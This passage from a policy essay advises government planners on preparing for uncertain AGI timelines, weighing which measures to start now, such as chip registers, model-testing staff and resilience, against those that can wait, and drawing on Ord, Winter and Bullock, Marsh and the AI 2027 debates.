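Ord uses his own profession to show how little an uncertain date should change some plans. A book takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, reports that Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. METR's later findings at Anthropic might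 reasonably make someone more worried. But even if the chance were two in five, the book would keep 60% of its value.

*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people abandon good projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which tend to be worse. Suppose a slow project achieves nothing in 2027, 2 units in 2028 and 4 in 2029. Its replacement takes half of 2027 to find and then achieves 2 units a year. By the end of 2029, the slow project has achieved 6 units and the replacement 5, so switching would be a mistake even if AGI arrived at the start of 2030.

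Longer timelines also favour plans that don't rely on present circumstances. Nine years ago there were no large language models, and by 2035 a bubble may have burst and wiped out today's leading companies, or China may have invaded Taiwan. An agreement tied to one company's current model could be useless by then, while officials who know how to test any model would still be valuable.

People do better work when they specialise, so the ministry can cover the range of possible dates by having some analysts ask what would help if AGI arrived in 2029 and others ask the same about 2040. Individual analysts don't need to spend a fifth of every day on early AGI.

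### Which work can wait?

Analysts who choose a timeline still have to decide when to do the work. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord explained why some work on reducing catastrophic risks is worth more when done early and some when done late. One large advantage of working close to the event is that people can see what they are dealing with. Ord calls the difficulty of seeing this from further away "nearsightedness".

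California's SB 1047 shows how quickly detailed AI rules can become outdated. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recall that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Legislators passed it in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. If the governor had signed the bill, the legislature would have needed to pass another to correct the threshold. Legislators can often wait to write detailed rules for future systems, or they can pass a more general law and let regulators set the details later.

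Other work has to start early because its steps come in sequence, a property Ord calls serial depth. Suppose two countries want to check that neither is secretly training a powerful model. Engineers need a year to design the monitoring equipment and another to test it. Diplomats then need a year to agree on its use, and technicians need two years to install it. That makes five years, so work on a system that must be running by 2032 has to begin by the start of 2027. Hiring more people may shorten each step, but it doesn't allow the steps to happen at the same time.

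Training and recruitment also belong near the beginning, because people trained or recruited early can work for longer and train others. The choice of direction belongs there too, since a large programme is much harder to redirect than a small one.

A ministry that prepares for early AGI now can leave some preparations for late AGI until later, such as drafting a labour-market policy for 2040. Waiting doesn't work for projects that need 15 years, such as building up a country's own expertise in chips, because starting five years later delays the benefits by five years.

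| Start now | Can usually wait |
|---|---|
| Hiring and training people who can test models | Testing a model that doesn't exist yet |
| Laws that let regulators demand information | The exact size of model a rule should cover |
| Equipment for checking an international agreement | The limits an agreement would set |
| Replacing vulnerable computers in hospitals | Plans for dealing with one company's current product |

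### Which policies hold up on several timelines?

The November 2025 joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, contains a list of policies that both camps support. They want:

- research into making AI systems behave as people intend, along with ways of controlling systems that don't;
- no autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions;
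- independent audits, safety reports, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- technical experts in government who can follow what AI companies are doing;
- the spread of useful AI through the economy;
- a watch for any secret intelligence explosion.

The camps often want the same policy for different reasons. The *AI 2027* team wants information from the companies mainly because an intelligence explosion could start inside them unseen. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen, but still think openness helps society manage ordinary risks. That makes the list more useful to a government that hasn't decided whom to believe. Both camps also want officials to look out for a secret intelligence explosion, but the list is too general to cover what they should do if they find one. The *AI 2027* team might want to stop the training, while Narayanan and Kapoor might expect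 outside bottlenecks to slow the explosion anyway.

Winter and Bullock call a more ambitious version of the same approach **radical optionality**. They think transformative AI may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also think governments will have to oversee it somehow, and that building the capacity to do so takes years. So they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but rapidly acquire the information, staff and legal powers they might need later.

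Many of Winter and Bullock's proposals would place very little burden on companies. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required about five companies to report to the Commerce Department every few months, which the two liken to sending an email. The government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the order it was based on. Winter and Bullock also recommend *if-then* rules, which take effect only when something specified happens. For example, a law might require a developer to meet stricter security standards if its model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided.

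Winter and Bullock's radical proposal is to put almost no limit on what governments spend on such measures, in political capital as well as money. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be worthwhile, because the remaining 5% might improve the most important invention in history. But a finance minister could hear the same argument for a hundred measures and would still have to choose between them. Political capital is even scarcer than money, since a government that spends it on AI auditors can't spend it on AI-related tax reform. Still, the argument is a good reason for governments to spend far more than they do now. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times what the United States gives its counterpart, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

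One of Marsh's main aims in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* is to prepare for a deal with China. The piece is a guest post for the AI Futures Project and doesn't state the group's official position. He wants a small committee of Congress to spend two years investigating what AI companies are building. He also wants the government to start a register of the location and ownership of advanced AI chips, and to develop equipment that would restrict a data centre to *inference* (running finished models). A country could then stop training new models without switching off the services that its hospitals and companies rely on. Both projects get harder every year because there are more chips to find and more data centres to modify.

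In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a fuller proposal of its own. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence to 2040, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone who holds the normal-technology view would see little reason for a deal to delay something they don't expect, but they might still support the chip register because it would help to enforce export controls.

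The case for **resilience** depends least on the date, because hospitals and power companies already face cyberattacks, but resilience doesn't always pay for itself. Suppose a government can replace its hospitals' vulnerable computers for €50 million. Ordinary attacks cost the hospitals €8 million a year, and the new computers would prevent half of that. They would save €40 million over ten years, €10 million less than they cost. If there is also a 20% chance that much better AI leads to an attack costing €200 million, and the new computers would prevent half of that damage, the expected savings rise by €20 million and the project becomes worthwhile. If no such attack comes, the government loses €10 million rather than the whole €50 million, because the computers still prevent ordinary attacks.

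Like the rideout strategy, of which it is a large part, resilience is also something that a middle power can mostly pursue alone.

### Where do these policies conflict?

**Security can reduce openness.** Winter and Bullock want the US government to help companies protect their models from foreign spies. Marsh agrees that this would make theft much harder, but he worries that it would let a company hide a sudden advance, since poor security works a little like transparency. The joint essay calls for important information to reach the public quickly. Companies could meet some of these aims by guarding their models while reporting the models' abilities to the government. Foreign ministries might still learn nothing, so an allied government would need to ask for access to the reports.

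**Spreading AI can make control harder.** The joint essay supports diffusion partly because defenders learn to use AI against attacks, but it also opposes giving AI autonomous control of critical systems. A power company might need its defensive AI to shut down part of a network within seconds, before anyone can approve it. The company could let the AI disconnect office computers automatically but require an engineer's approval before it acts on the grid. Someone still has to decide which actions need approval at every hospital, port and water company.

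**New powers can harm the people they are meant to protect.** Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because a government could use them against its opponents, and they cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a warning. They think model testing and whistleblower protection are much harder to abuse. That is probably true, but a government could still use test results to choose which models to buy for surveillance.

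**A policy meant to keep options open can close off others.** If governments wait to impose strict rules until the need is clear, companies will build more data centres, acquire more customers and hire more lobbyists. Winter and Bullock say a treaty prohibiting frontier development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Marsh would reply that a deal will be harder to verify in five years than today. A chip register would help both sides. Export controls are more contentious, even among the AI Futures Project's staff, because they may slow China now but make it more self-sufficient later.

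The policies also differ in what they would leave behind if AGI turned out to be decades away:

| Policy | Main cost | Use if AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, audits and whistleblower protection | Company time and some risk of leaks | Better oversight of ordinary products |
| Government experts who test models | Competitive salaries | Better purchasing and regulation |
| Chip register | Intelligence work and company paperwork | Enforcing export controls |
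| Inference-only equipment | Research, plus a few thousand installers and auditors | Very little |
| Stronger security for models | Higher costs and less openness | Protection against industrial espionage |
| Resilience | Potentially very large capital spending | Protection against ordinary attacks and failures |

Of the measures discussed here, inference-only equipment is the one whose value depends most on AGI arriving early, so a government unsure of the date could pay for the design and trials but postpone installation. Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress stalled and transformative AI was clearly not coming. They may be underestimating the measures' value, since officials who understand AI would still be useful for writing a hospital's contract with a software company.

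A ministry that prepares for early AGI also risks its reputation. Ord warns that when people hear a single year, they treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. But given Brundage's point about urgency, analysts may also be tempted to give an alarming date, because ministers might ignore anything vaguer. The head of planning can avoid both problems by telling her minister, for instance, that there is a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2031, and explaining what the ministry would do in either case. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, he will have less reason to ignore her next warning.
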